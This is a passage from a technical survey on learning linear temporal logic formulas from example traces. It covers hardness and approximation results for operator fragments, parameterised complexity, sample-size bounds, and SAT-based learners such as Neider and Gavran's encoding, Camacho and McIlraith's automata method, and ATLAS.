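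For {G, ∨}, the traces with shortened blocks become positive, and the one with only long blocks becomes negative. A chain of nested G's can specify what may occur in order: c's, then any mixture of a's and b's, then c's again, with at most M alternations from a to b in one chosen block. One such chain for each number in the hitting set, joined by ∨, separates the sample. Each chain must locate its block separately, which adds about 8m nodes, so the blocks must be longer to preserve the gap. Mascle and colleagues use M = 2m². For m = 3, a hitting set of one number then gives a formula of size 129, and an instance that needs two numbers requires a formula of size at least 204.

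### Until and the other binary operators

The classification leaves out the until operator. In *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas* (2025), Bordais, Neider and Roy study 14 binary operators: until, three variants of it, and ten Boolean operators, including ∨, implication and equivalence. They find that the learning problem is NP-complete if formulas can use at least one of these operators without limit, regardless of which of X, F, G and ¬ are also available. A proof for one operator does not automatically cover another, because replacing an operator can make the formula larger, as when a ∨ b becomes ¬(¬a ∧ ¬b). Bordais and colleagues therefore group operators that can share a reduction, such as ∨ and implication.

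As in their SAT proof, traces are infinite and several propositions can hold at the same step. Their reduction for ∨ uses traces that never change and two propositions for each number j, namely aj for "j is in the set" and bj for "j is not in the set". Their example has the sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4} and {1, 4} and allows a hitting set of size 2. At every step, the traces contain:

- positive trace for {1, 2, 3}: a1, a2, a3, b4
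- positive trace for {2, 4}: b1, a2, b3, a4
- positive trace for {1, 4}: a1, b2, b3, a4
- negative trace: b1, b2, b3, b4

The hitting set {1, 4} gives the formula a1 ∨ a4, of size 3. If implication is the only connective, b1 ⇒ a4 also works. Conversely, each positive trace differs from the negative one only in the propositions aj and bj for the numbers j in its set, so a formula that separates the two must contain at least one of these propositions, whatever operators it uses. A formula of size 3 can contain at most two propositions, so their numbers form a hitting set of size at most 2. Negation doesn't allow a smaller formula, because ¬b1 is true exactly where a1 is. Bordais and colleagues measure size by counting distinct subformulas, but the argument also holds when size is the number of tree nodes.

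Some of the other operators need different proofs. A chain of equivalences such as a ⇔ b ⇔ c is true exactly when an even number of its propositions are false, so for equivalence Bordais and colleagues start from a problem about linear equations modulo 2 instead of hitting set. The until operator contributes nothing on a trace that never changes, so in the longer version of the paper they use traces that change for several steps before they settle, with separate propositions for pairs of numbers.

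All these proofs need formulas whose number of binary operators grows with the input. LTL learning becomes easy if formulas may contain at most a fixed number n of binary operators and may not use until or its variants. Bordais and colleagues prove that it then takes only logarithmic space (working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length), and therefore can be done in polynomial time. The reason is the same as for {F, G, X}. Formulas without binary operators reduce to a few shapes, and their number is proportional to the number of propositions times the size limit. A formula with at most n binary operators combines a bounded number of these simpler formulas.

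The restriction still allows useful specifications. For example, F G M ⇒ F G T, which has one binary operator, means "if the system eventually settles in mode M, it eventually settles in the target T". But the number of combinations grows exponentially with n. Ten binary operators can join eleven propositions, and with 20 propositions to choose from, each plain or negated, there are about 4 · 10¹⁷ ways to fill the eleven places. For a fixed n, the number of combinations is polynomial in the number of propositions, so the problem still counts as easy, but the degree of the polynomial grows with n and is 11 when n is 10. Bordais and colleagues conjecture that allowing a fixed number of untils would not change the result.

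In LTL, the hardness comes from choosing which propositions to combine. In computation tree logic (CTL), it can also come from choosing quantifiers. CTL describes systems whose future can branch, and each of its temporal operators carries a quantifier. ∃X φ means that φ holds in some next state, and ∀X φ means that it holds in every next state. The quantifiers in a row of 20 such operators in front of one proposition can be chosen in about a million ways, one for each subset of the numbers 1 to 20. Bordais and colleagues use this correspondence to encode the hitting set problem, so CTL learning with X is NP-complete even without binary operators. Without X, and with a fixed number of Boolean connectives, it is in P.

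Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) formulas describe what groups of agents can achieve by choosing their strategies. Under the same limit on connectives and without X, learning with two agents is in P if formulas can use only one of F and G, and NP-complete if they can use both. With three agents, it is NP-complete even with F alone.

### One letter or several propositions per step

Mascle and colleagues show that learning formulas that use only ∨ is in P, and Bordais and colleagues prove it NP-complete. Both results are correct because the learning problems differ. Bordais and colleagues list four differences: in their version, each step of a trace carries a set of propositions instead of a single letter, the set of propositions is part of the input, traces are infinite, and the size bound is written in unary.

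Whether a formula with only ∨ is true depends only on the first step of the trace. If each step has exactly one letter, the formula must mention the first letter of every positive trace, because no other letter can make it true there. For positive traces that start with a, b and d, the only candidate is a ∨ b ∨ d, up to order and repetition, and it works if no negative trace starts with any of these letters. If several propositions hold at the first step, each positive trace offers several ways to satisfy the formula. In the example with four numbers, any of a1, a2 or a3 makes the formula true on the first positive trace. Finding a small set of propositions that covers all the positive traces is the hitting set problem.

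The fragment is hard only when it has both sets of propositions and a large alphabet. For any fixed number of propositions, the number of disjunctions to try is constant; three propositions give only seven. A large alphabet alone does not make the fragment hard, because the argument about first letters works for any number of letters. The other two differences do not affect the hardness. Whether a trace ends is irrelevant to a formula that looks only at the first step, and the unary bound matters only for membership in NP.

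Hardness results for traces with one letter per step also hold for traces with a set of propositions per step, since a set can contain just one proposition. The polynomial-time algorithms are harder to extend. The one for {G, ∧} depends on a ∧ b never being true, but a robot can hold a cup and stand by the sink at the same time. The easy cases in the ∧ and ∨ columns of the table therefore may not apply to a learner that has to choose among many sensor readings.

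### What the classification leaves open

The open problem that Mascle and colleagues pose about until includes fixed alphabets. The hardness proof by Bordais and colleagues does not settle that case, because it needs more and more propositions as the instance grows. The padding argument does not extend to until directly. F and G depend only on whether something holds somewhere, or everywhere, in the rest of the trace, whereas until also depends on what comes in between. On the padded example, the formula

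a U (b ∧ X b)

means that the first b is directly followed by another. It holds on the positive trace, where abba supplies the first b, and fails on the tails that begin with baba and aaab. Until can thus separate traces that F and G cannot, so a hardness proof for two letters would need a new construction or a new bound on the size of such formulas.

The block construction would need new bounds as well. The existing ones are based on formulas using about three nodes per letter, while a chain of untils such as a U (b U a) needs only about two.

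Mascle and colleagues also leave open how infinite traces affect most of their results. The reduction for {F, ∨} still works if every trace ends with one extra letter repeated forever. In the other reductions, the extra letter might give a formula new ways to separate the positive traces from the negative ones, and they did not check whether the size bounds still hold.

Another open question is whether the problem stays hard when the number of traces is fixed. Every LTL reduction described here adds positive or negative traces as the hitting set instance grows, so none of them proves hardness for, say, five positive and five negative traces. Long traces alone are not an obstacle when the alphabet and the limit on formula size are fixed, because trying every formula then takes time proportional to the total amount of trace data.

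## Approximation and the role of formula size

Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm always finds the smallest separating formula, but a fast algorithm might still always find one nearly as small. An α-approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and either correctly reports that no separating formula exists or returns one at most α times as large as the smallest. Pitt and Warmuth proved that no constant α is possible for automata unless P = NP. For formulas, whether a constant α is possible depends on the operators allowed. A factor of 3 is possible with only X and ∧, but no constant factor is possible with only F and ∧ unless P = NP.

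### A factor of three for "next" and "and"

A formula built from X and ∧ lists some positions and requires a particular letter at each. If it tests w positions and the last of them is p, it needs p − 1 X's, w letters and w − 1 ∧'s, which makes p + 2(w − 1) nodes. A learner can therefore reject negative traces in two ways. It can reach further into the traces, at one node per step, or test more positions, at two nodes each. Take this sample:

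- positive traces: aaaaaa and aaabaa
- negative traces: baaaab, abaaab and aabaab

The positive traces disagree at position 4, so no formula of this fragment can test that position. Among the other early positions, each negative trace has a single b, in a different place for each trace. A formula that tests only positions before 6 must therefore test positions 1, 2 and 3, as a ∧ X(a ∧ X a) does with 7 nodes. Testing position 6 alone rejects all three negative traces, and X X X X X a does this with only 6 nodes. If this shared difference came at position 8 instead, the formula with three letters would be smaller.

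The algorithm of Mascle and colleagues deals with this trade-off by trying every possible last position L. For each L, it considers the positions up to L at which all positive traces agree. It picks the one that rejects the most negative traces, then the one that rejects the most of those left, and so on until no negative traces remain. It returns the smallest formula found across all values of L. The running time is on the order of nℓ³ for n negative traces and traces of length at most ℓ.

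Picking positions greedily can use more nodes than necessary. Suppose there are six negative traces. One position rejects traces 1, 2, 4 and 5, a second rejects 1, 2 and 3, and a third rejects 4, 5 and 6. The greedy algorithm picks the first position because it rejects the most traces. It then needs both of the others to reject traces 3 and 6, although those two alone would have been enough.

The formula it returns is nevertheless always less than three times the minimum size. Let L be the last position that some minimal formula tests. That formula has at least L nodes. When the algorithm tries the same L, it picks at most L positions, so its formula has at most L + 2(L − 1) = 3L − 2 nodes. This argument does not use the greedy choice, so a formula that tests every available position up to L would also meet the guarantee, even though it only lists what the positive traces have in common.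 The greedy choice gives a second guarantee, a factor of 1 + ln n for n negative traces, which is better than 3 only when n is at most seven.

The same idea works for X and ∨, but there a formula can list several letters for each position. The factor rises to 2|Σ| + 1, where |Σ| is the number of letters in the alphabet. For a two-letter alphabet, the factor is 5.

A polynomial-time approximation scheme would provide, for every ε > 0, a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a formula at most 1 + ε times the minimum size. Mascle and colleagues prove that neither fragment has such a scheme unless P = NP. They start from vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few vertices of a graph as possible so that every edge has a chosen endpoint. This is a hitting set problem in which every set has two elements, and it is hard to approximate within some constant factor even if every vertex has exactly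 three edges.

Their two-letter reduction, described above, turns a graph with v vertices into a sample whose smallest formula has v + 1 + 2k nodes, where k is the size of the smallest vertex cover. Because the graphs are restricted to three edges per vertex, k is at least half of v. A graph with 100 vertices, for example, has 150 edges, and each vertex covers only three of them, so k is at least 50. If k is 60, the smallest formula has 221 nodes, and a formula within 1% of that size has at most two extra nodes, which correspond to at most one extra vertex in the cover. An approximation scheme for formulas would therefore give one for vertex cover on these graphs, which cannot exist unless P = NP. The best possible approximation factor for X and ∧ is between 1 and 3, but its exact value is unknown.

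In their 2021 conference paper, Fijalkow and Lagarde gave a greedy algorithm with approximation factor log n and claimed that no polynomial-time algorithm could improve on that factor unless P = NP. They withdrew the claim in a later version with Mascle. The original proof showed only that the number of tested positions is hard to approximate, but formula size also includes the X operators. With 100 positions to choose from, doubling the size of the hitting set from 5 to 10 increases the formula size from 111 to 121, or only 9%.

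### A logarithmic barrier for "eventually"

Formulas in the fragment with F and ∧ have no long chains of X's, so a poor choice of hitting set makes them larger by a significant proportion. The reduction with a large alphabet turns a smallest hitting set of size k into a smallest formula of size 3k − 1, and any separating formula of size s yields a hitting set of size at most (s + 2)/3. So a formula twice as large as necessary corresponds to a hitting set about twice as large as necessary.

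Dinur and Steurer proved in 2014 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates hitting set within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n for any ε > 0, where n is the number of sets. Mascle and colleagues transfer this bound to LTL(F, ∧) when the alphabet is part of the input. Here n is the number of negative traces, and the bound holds even with a single positive trace. Because ln n grows without limit, from about 4.6 for a hundred negative traces to 9.2 for ten thousand, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant factor unless P = NP.

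Two extensions follow from their constructions, although they do not state them. In the reduction with F and ∨, a separating formula of size s mentions at most (s + 1)/2 letters, and these letters always include a hitting set. The logarithmic barrier therefore also applies to every negation-free fragment that contains F and ∨, where n is now the number of positive traces. A small alphabet does not seem to remove the barrier. In the three-letter construction for LTL(F, ∧), a hitting set of size k requires about 6kM nodes, plus an overhead that does not depend on the block length M. If the blocks are long enough, the overhead becomes negligible, and formula size is again almost proportional to hitting-set size.

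On the samples that the large-alphabet reduction produces, the greedy method finds a hitting set within a factor of about ln n of the smallest, which brings it close to the barrier. No such guarantee is known for the fragment as a whole. The 2021 paper announced an algorithm with factor n for LTL(F, ∧), but according to the later version, nothing is known about upper bounds for any hard fragment except the two with X and a single connective.

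An approximation guarantee may be impossible for samples with many positive traces. An approximation algorithm also has to determine whether any formula separates the sample, and this is already NP-complete for formulas built from F and ∧ in the setting of Fortin and colleagues. In that setting, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor, however large, unless P = NP.

### Which quantity makes the search slow

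The worst-case results combine several quantities that need not grow together. A sample can have many traces, or long ones, and still have a small separating formula. These quantities affect the running time of the simplest exact algorithm differently.

It goes through all formulas in order of size and computes, for each one, a table of its truth values at every position of every trace. The table for φ ∧ ψ follows from the tables for φ and ψ, so each new formula takes time proportional to n · ℓ. To bound the number of formulas, one counts syntax trees. Those of size up to k have at most 4^k shapes, and each node carries a letter or one of the five operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, so there are at most (|Σ| + 5)^k ways to label a tree. Mascle and colleagues conclude that the algorithm takes time on the order of

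(4|Σ| + 20)^k · n · ℓ

plus a term for reading the alphabet. Twice as many traces, or traces twice as long, double the running time. With five letters, one more node in the formula multiplies the bound by 40.

The bound overcounts, because a node with two children cannot carry a letter or an F. Fijalkow and Lagarde note that the number of formulas over two letters grows roughly as 7^k, while the bound grows as 28^k. An exact count gives about 5 million formulas with at most ten nodes, compared with the bound's 300 trillion. For five letters, the number of formulas grows by a factor of about 9.3 per node, compared with 40 in the bound. This growth is still exponential, although practical enumerators avoid many of the remaining formulas.

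If k is fixed, say at 10, the problem is no longer hard, even when the alphabet is part of the input. A formula of size 10 contains at most five letters, so the number of candidates grows at most like |Σ|⁵.

The hardness proofs for fixed alphabets do not contradict this, because their formulas grow with the instance. For example, with the operator X and a two-letter alphabet, the formula's length has to exceed the number of elements to choose from.

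### Formula size as a parameter

For a fixed k, running times of 2^k · N and N^k are both polynomial in the input size N. With k = 10 and N = 1,000, however, the first is about a million steps and the second is 10³⁰. Parameterised complexity distinguishes the two. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · N^c, where f can be any computable function and c does not depend on k. A larger k can therefore increase the running time, but not the exponent of N. *Backdoors into Heterogeneous Classes of SAT and CSP* (2015) gives this definition and the basic theory.

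For a fixed alphabet Σ, the naive algorithm shows that learning a formula of size k is fixed-parameter tractable in k. It doesn't show this when Σ is part of the input, because its running time includes |Σ| raised to a power that grows with k.

That dependence is probably unavoidable. Hitting set, parameterised by the size k of the hitting set, is complete for the class W[2], which researchers presume to be larger than FPT. In *A Survey on Parameterized Inapproximability*, Ren (2021) states this assumption for set cover, an equivalent problem, as the claim that no algorithm solves it in time f(k) · N^c. Hardness transfers from one parameterised problem to another if the reduction keeps the new parameter below some function of the old one. The reduction with F and ∨ turns k into 2k, and the one with F and ∧ turns it into 3k − 1, so learning formulas of these fragments is W[2]-hard when the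 alphabet is part of the input.

No published source appears to draw this conclusion, although it follows from the two reductions by Mascle and colleagues and the known result about hitting set. They suggest studying the problem's parameterised complexity in future work, for instance with the formula size or the number of traces fixed.

The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. *Constant Approximating Parameterized k-SetCover is W[2]-hard* (2022) shows that, for every constant c, it is W[2]-hard to distinguish instances with a solution of size k from those without one of size ck. Both reductions convert formulas back into hitting sets of proportional size, so no algorithm that takes time f(k) · N^c′, for some constant c′, can guarantee a formula within any constant factor of the minimum unless FPT = W[2].

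The argument also applies to the limit on binary operators. In Bordais and colleagues' reduction for ∨, a hitting set of size k corresponds to a formula with k − 1 binary operators. Therefore, unless FPT = W[2], the degree of the polynomial bounding the running time must grow with this limit in every algorithm, as it does in theirs.

Much less is known about the number of traces as a parameter. A related result comes from description logics, which describe elements of a graph-shaped database by their properties and neighbours. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* (Funk, Jung and Voellmer, 2025) proves that finding a description of bounded size is NP-complete even with one positive and one negative example and a fixed vocabulary of three names. The hardness proof also reduces from hitting set. Its negative example is a graph with a separate path branching from the root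 for each set, so one example replaces many traces. A trace cannot branch, so the proof leaves the question open for LTL.

### How many traces a formula of a given size needs

Formula size also affects how much data a learner needs to produce a reliable result. A formula that separates the sample may misclassify new traces, and the more formulas the learner can choose from, the more likely one of them is to fit the sample by chance.

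A standard calculation makes this precise. Suppose that some unknown formula of size at most k determines which traces are positive, and call another formula *bad* if it misclassifies more than a fraction ε of the traces that the same source produces. If the traces are independent, a given bad formula classifies m of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most (4|Σ| + 20)^k formulas of size up to k. The probability that at least one bad formula among them separates the sample is therefore at most (4|Σ| + 20)^k · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

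m ≥ (1/ε) · (k ln(4|Σ| + 20) + ln(1/δ))

With at least this many traces, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every separating formula of size at most k has an error of at most ε.

Take five letters, an error of at most 10% and a confidence of 95%, so that ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A subword formula that lists ten events in order has size 29. For k = 29 the bound gives

10 · (29 · 3.69 + 3.00) ≈ 1,100 traces.

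A learner that always finds a smallest formula returns one of size at most 29 here, so 1,100 traces are enough. A learner that only guarantees a formula within a factor of 3 of the smallest may return one of size 87, for which the bound gives about 3,240 traces, about three times as many. If the factor were ln m, which no known algorithm guarantees for F and ∧, the bound would give about 9,870 traces.

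These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and overcounting the formulas inflates them. Using the true growth factor of about 9.3 per node reduces 1,100 to about 680 and 3,240 to about 1,970. The ratio between them hardly changes because the term with k dominates in both cases.

The calculation shows why a learner should prefer small formulas even if nobody is going to read them. Trying size 1, then 2, then 3 until a formula fits is called *bounded fitting*, a term from *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts* (ten Cate, Funk and colleagues, 2023). Funk and colleagues count several LTL learners as examples of it. Such a learner does not have to know the size of the target in advance, because it stops at or before that size. For the description logics studied in the paper, the number of examples it needs grows only linearly with the size of the target. This guarantee still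 holds if the learner doubles the size limit each time instead of raising it by one.

Other reasonable preferences do not offer this protection. Funk and colleagues examine learners that always return the most general description that fits the examples. In one of their constructions, the correct description is a single name, A, and a third of the probability falls on 2^n negative paths. The most general description accepts every path that the sample has not ruled out, so the learner misclassifies at least a sixth of new examples until it has seen at least half of the paths. For n = 30, half of the paths is more than 500 million. Bounded fitting tries A in its first round because it starts with the smallest descriptions.

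Learning can be computationally hard even when there are enough examples. Funk and colleagues show that, for the description logics they consider, learning with such guarantees in polynomial time would mean either that randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time or that RSA encryption could be broken efficiently, depending on the available operators. Both consequences are considered unlikely.

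The bound on m also holds only if the traces are independent draws from the same source as the traces on which the formula will later be used, and if their labels are correct. A thousand traces cut from one long recording of a robot are not independent, and neither are a thousand repetitions of one person's routine. Even with independent traces, a formula with an error of at most 10% can make a serious mistake. If the robot spills water in only 2% of its runs, a formula that ignores spilling can still meet the guarantee.

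## Learning with SAT solvers

Bordais and colleagues proved LTL learning hard by translating SAT instances into samples. Neider and Gavran translate samples into SAT instances, which gave them the first learner for full LTL that needs no templates. For a given sample and size n, they build a propositional formula Φn that is satisfiable exactly when some LTL formula with n distinct subformulas separates the sample. They then run a SAT solver, which either finds values for the variables that make Φn true or reports that there are none. SAT is NP-complete, so the translation doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case, but modern solvers can handle many formulas with millions of variables.

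### Encoding an unknown formula

Neider and Gavran represent the unknown formula as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which is its syntax tree with repeated parts merged. The graph has one node for each distinct subformula. They number the nodes from 1 to n so that every node has a higher number than its children. The root is then node n, and node 1 is always a proposition. For the formula (p U G q) ∨ (F G q), one possible numbering is

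1: q, 2: p, 3: G q, 4: F G q, 5: p U G q, 6: the whole formula

The propositional formula Φn has three groups of variables, each of which is true or false:

- label(i, λ) means that node i carries the label λ, which is a proposition or an operator.
- left(i, j) and right(i, j) mean that node j is the left or right child of node i. They exist only for j < i, which rules out cycles.
- holds(w, i, t) means that the subformula at node i holds at step t of trace w.

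In the example, label(5, U), left(5, 2) and right(5, 3) are true, because node 5 is the until operator, with p on its left and G q on its right.

The first set of constraints ensures that the labels and children describe a formula. Every node has exactly one label, every node after node 1 has exactly one left and one right child, and the label of node 1 is a proposition. Operators with one argument ignore the right child, and propositions ignore both. To express "exactly one label" for a node, one clause requires at least one label and further clauses forbid each pair of labels.

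The other constraints fill in a table of truth values, like the one for the cup formula, except that the row headings are now unknown. Each rule therefore starts with a condition on the label. For a finite trace w with ℓ steps, the rules for four kinds of node are:

- Proposition p: label(i, p) → holds(w, i, t) if p is true at step t of the trace, and label(i, p) → ¬holds(w, i, t) if it is false.
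- Or: label(i, ∨) ∧ left(i, j) ∧ right(i, k) → [holds(w, i, t) ↔ holds(w, j, t) ∨ holds(w, k, t)].
- Next: label(i, X) ∧ left(i, j) → [holds(w, i, t) ↔ holds(w, j, t + 1)] for t < ℓ. At the last step, label(i, X) → ¬holds(w, i, ℓ).
- Until: label(i, U) ∧ left(i, j) ∧ right(i, k) → [holds(w, i, t) ↔ for some s from t to ℓ, holds(w, k, s) and holds(w, j, r) for every r from t to s − 1].

Propositional logic has no "for some" or "for every", so the until rule has to list all the cases. On a trace with three steps, the right-hand side for step 1 is

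holds(w, k, 1) ∨ [holds(w, j, 1) ∧ holds(w, k, 2)] ∨ [holds(w, j, 1) ∧ holds(w, j, 2) ∧ holds(w, k, 3)]

The rules for the other operators follow the same pattern. Finally, the root must be true at the start of every positive trace and false at the start of every negative one:

- holds(w, n, 1) for every w in P
- ¬holds(w, n, 1) for every w in N

### A two-node example

For the earlier sample P = {ab} and N = {aab}, Φ1 is unsatisfiable because no single letter separates the two traces. The label a violates the constraint for the negative trace, and the label b violates the constraint for the positive trace.

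For n = 2, the root is node 2 and its only possible child is node 1. Suppose the solver sets label(2, X) to true. The positive trace requires holds(ab, 2, 1), and by the rule for X this equals holds(ab, 1, 2). Node 1 must therefore be true at the second step of ab, which leaves only the label b. The rules then determine all the remaining values:

| Node | ab, steps 1–2 | aab, steps 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
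| 1: b | 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 2: X b | 1 0 | 0 1 0 |

The root's row starts with 1 for ab and 0 for aab, as required, so Φ2 is satisfiable, and the labels and children give the formula X b. If the solver had started with label(2, F), it would have reached a contradiction with either label for node 1, because F a and F b both hold on aab.

### Why the first success is minimal

The learner builds and solves Φ1, Φ2, Φ3 and so on until one is satisfiable, then returns the formula that the solver's solution describes. If Φn is the first satisfiable one, no smaller formula separates the sample, because a separating formula with m < n distinct subformulas would have made Φm satisfiable. The loop ends for any sample without contradictions, because the catalogue formula, which lists all the differences between the traces, separates every such sample.

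The constraints do not require every node to be connected to the root. For n = 5, a solution could encode X b and leave three nodes unconnected. At the first satisfiable n, however, every solution uses all n nodes, because removing an unused node would give a solution for n − 1, which the solver has already ruled out.

The loop spends most of its work ruling out sizes that are too small. If the smallest formula has eight subformulas, the solver must first prove that no formula with one to seven separates the sample. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (2020) uses a binary search over n instead. This works because if one size is satisfiable, all larger sizes are too. If φ separates the sample, so does φ ∨ φ, which has one more subformula. A binary search calls the solver less often, but some calls test sizes above the minimum, where the encoding is larger. The solver must also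 still prove that the size just below the minimum is too small.

The result is minimal in the number of distinct subformulas, not in the number of tree nodes. After finding one formula, the learner can add a constraint that excludes it and run the solver again to find another. This is useful because several minimal formulas with different meanings may fit the same sample.

Neider and Gavran tried the learner on Zookeeper, a system that coordinates groups of computers. When the computers elect a leader, messages can arrive in an order that makes two of them commit to different leaders. The sample consisted of 20 runs with this outcome as positive traces and 20 normal runs as negative ones, with twelve propositions. The learner returned

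¬recv(2, 1) U comm(1)

which means that computer 1 receives no message from computer 2 before it commits. That is the difference between the two schedules. But the choice of propositions mattered. Neider and Gavran left out which leader each computer had committed to, because otherwise the learner could have separated the runs by restating that the two had chosen differently. They also acknowledge that the experiment took a lot of manual work.

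### How the encoding grows

With formula size n = 10, five propositions, eight operators and 100 traces of ten steps each, the SAT encoding has 10,220 variables. Of these, 10 · 13 = 130 are for labels, 10 · 9 = 90 are for children, and 10 · 1,000 = 10,000 are for truth values, one for each node at each step of each trace. For a fixed set of propositions, the number of variables is on the order of n² + n · |S|, where |S| is the total length of the traces.

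The 220 variables for labels and children determine the other 10,000, so the solver only has to search over assignments to those 220. The traces add no candidates to this search, but they increase the computation needed to check each one.

The constraints grow much faster than the variables. The until rule needs a separate copy for each node and each pair of possible children. With ten nodes, there are 285 such combinations. On a trace with ten steps, the right-hand sides of one copy contain 220 variable occurrences, so for 100 traces the until rule alone produces about 6.3 million. The effect of doubling a quantity depends on which one it is:

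| Change | Variables | Variable occurrences in the until rule |
|---|---|---|
| n = 10, 100 traces of 10 steps | 10,220 | 6.3 million |
| 200 traces | 20,220 | 12.5 million |
| traces of 20 steps | 20,220 | 43.9 million |
| n = 20 | 20,640 | 54.3 million |

This agrees with Neider and Gavran's bound on the size of Φn, which is cubic in n and in the length of each trace, and linear in the number of traces. The encoding therefore has polynomial size, but solving it may still take exponential time.

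A shorter rule for until removes the cubic dependence on trace length. φ U ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. The right-hand side is then

holds(w, k, t) ∨ [holds(w, j, t) ∧ holds(w, i, t + 1)]

and at the last step just holds(w, k, ℓ). In the example, this reduces 6.3 million occurrences to about 0.8 million. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, use this kind of rule in their encoding for finite traces.

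### Infinite traces

Neider and Gavran originally designed the encoding for infinite traces. A computer cannot store an arbitrary infinite trace, so they allow only *ultimately periodic* ones, which consist of a finite beginning u followed by a finite part v that repeats forever. For example, a b c b c b c … has u = a and v = bc. Such traces are also called lassos, because u forms a line that leads into the loop v.

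From any step in the loop, the rest of the trace is the same as it was one round earlier, so every formula has the same truth value at both steps. The learner therefore needs only one copy of u and v. For a b c b c …, it stores three steps and treats step 2 as the successor of step 3.

In the rule for X, the step after the last stored step is the start of the loop. For example, X b holds at step 3 because b holds at step 2. For until, the search for ψ may have to run past the end of the loop and continue from its start. For example, c U b holds at step 3 because c holds there and b holds at step 2. A search that starts before the loop doesn't have to wrap around, since every step of the loop lies ahead of it.

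The short rule for until can fail on a loop. Consider the trace a a a … and the formula a U b. Only one step is stored, and it is its own successor. The formula is false because b never occurs, but the short rule only requires that

a U b holds ↔ b holds, or a holds and a U b holds

When a is true and b is false, this is satisfied whether a U b is true or false, so the solver could count the formula as true. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds the condition that ψ holds at the current step or a later one.

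### Learning through automata

Camacho and McIlraith look for an *alternating automaton* that mirrors the formula's structure, instead of looking for the formula itself. Unlike a DFA, an alternating automaton can split its run into branches that must all succeed, which corresponds to ∧, or choose one of several branches, which corresponds to ∨. It needs only one state for each subformula, whereas the size of the smallest equivalent DFA can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

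Their main variables record obligations for a certain subformula to hold at a certain step of a trace. On a positive trace, the root must hold at step 1. An obligation for φ ∧ ψ creates obligations for both parts, and one for φ ∨ ψ creates an obligation for at least one part. If an obligation reaches a proposition that is false at that step, the solver has a contradiction.

Negative traces are harder to handle this way because the automaton must reject them, which can mean ruling out exponentially many runs. Camacho and McIlraith instead require the negated formula to accept each negative trace. They reuse the same nodes rather than building a second automaton, and swap the rules so that φ ∨ ψ fails only if both φ and ψ fail.

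This removes half of each equivalence in Neider and Gavran's encoding, since a subformula's value matters only where there is an obligation. It also allows negation only directly in front of propositions. Two added operators preserve the logic's expressive power, but formula sizes are no longer comparable with those in the original encoding. A negated proposition counts as a single unit, so ¬fill U fetch has size 3 instead of 4. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of LTL learners, Neider and Roy (2025) judge the resulting encoding to be almost identical to the original. The automata explain the encoding in another way but do not shrink the space of formulas much.

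Camacho and McIlraith tested the method with a learner that proposes a formula and receives a counterexample whenever the proposal is wrong. It learned p U q from three positive and four negative traces, whereas uniquely determining the corresponding minimal DFA takes at least 22 words. The number of traces grew linearly with the size of the target formula, but the running time rose sharply once the size exceeded 8.

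In a second experiment, a planning program generated traces of an agent that ships five orders. There were four behaviours, each with its own fixed shipping order, and the learner had to distinguish one of them from the others. Ten traces per behaviour were enough for near-perfect accuracy, and most of the learned formulas had size 3. However, they did not describe the shipping order. One that classified every test trace correctly was

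¬shipped(o5) U stacks_avail(n4)

which says that order 5 remains unshipped until a certain number of stacks is available. It works because in this domain the shipping order affects when stacks become free. As a classifier it is perfect, but someone who wanted the agent to repeat the task could not use it as an instruction.

### Fixing the shape of the graph

In Neider and Gavran's encoding, the solver searches for the graph and its labels at the same time. Riener's method, in *Exact Synthesis of LTL Properties from Traces* (2019), first lists the possible unlabeled graph shapes and then uses a solver to look for suitable labels for each one.

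If we ignore the order of children and shapes in which an operator takes the same child twice, there are three shapes with three nodes:

- a chain, as in X X a
- a root with two leaves, as in a U b
- a root that shares a leaf with one of its children, as in a ∧ X a

Fixing the shape removes the variables for the children. Each rule then needs one copy per node instead of one for every pair of possible children. For ten nodes, this reduces the number of copies of the until rule from 285 to at most nine.

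This increases the number of subproblems. There are ten shapes with four nodes, and the number grows quickly as nodes are added. The learner needs only one successful shape to find a formula, but it has to rule out every shape of a given size to prove that no formula of that size exists. Riener's method does this, so it still finds a formula of minimum size. The subproblems are independent and can run on different processors, but information a solver derives from one shape does not automatically help with the next.

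Riener reports a twentyfold speedup over the previous best method and a more than proportional speedup from adding processors. This is possible because when one processor finds a formula early, the others can skip the remaining shapes. Circuit designers had already used the same idea to find small circuits that compute a given function. In *SAT Based Exact Synthesis using DAG Topology Families*, restricting the search to families of shapes cut running times by up to 63%.

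### Sketches

These methods all search the whole logic, but the user often already knows something about the formula. Neider and Gavran point out that such knowledge is easy to add as constraints on labels and children. For example, setting label(n, G) to true forces the formula to have the form G φ.

Lutz, Neider and Roy (2022), in *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic*, use learning from traces to help engineers write specifications. The engineer writes the parts of the formula that are easy to formalise and leaves holes for the rest. A SAT-based algorithm then fills the holes so that the completed formula separates the positive traces from the negative ones.

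A sketch may have no solution. For P = {ab} and N = {aab}, the sketch "X ?" can be completed with b, but nothing completes "F ?". If F φ holds on ab, then φ holds on ab or on b. Both are also endings of aab, so F φ holds on the negative trace too. Counting up from n = 1 always succeeds without a sketch, but an algorithm given a sketch must also be able to determine that no completion exists. Lutz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a completion exists is in NP.

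### ATLAS

A sketch fixes parts of a formula but cannot express more general requirements for the missing parts. Zhang and colleagues therefore let users write logical constraints on the whole syntax graph and specify a quantity to maximise or minimise. Their tool, ATLAS, translates these into a MaxSAT problem, a version of SAT with optional clauses.

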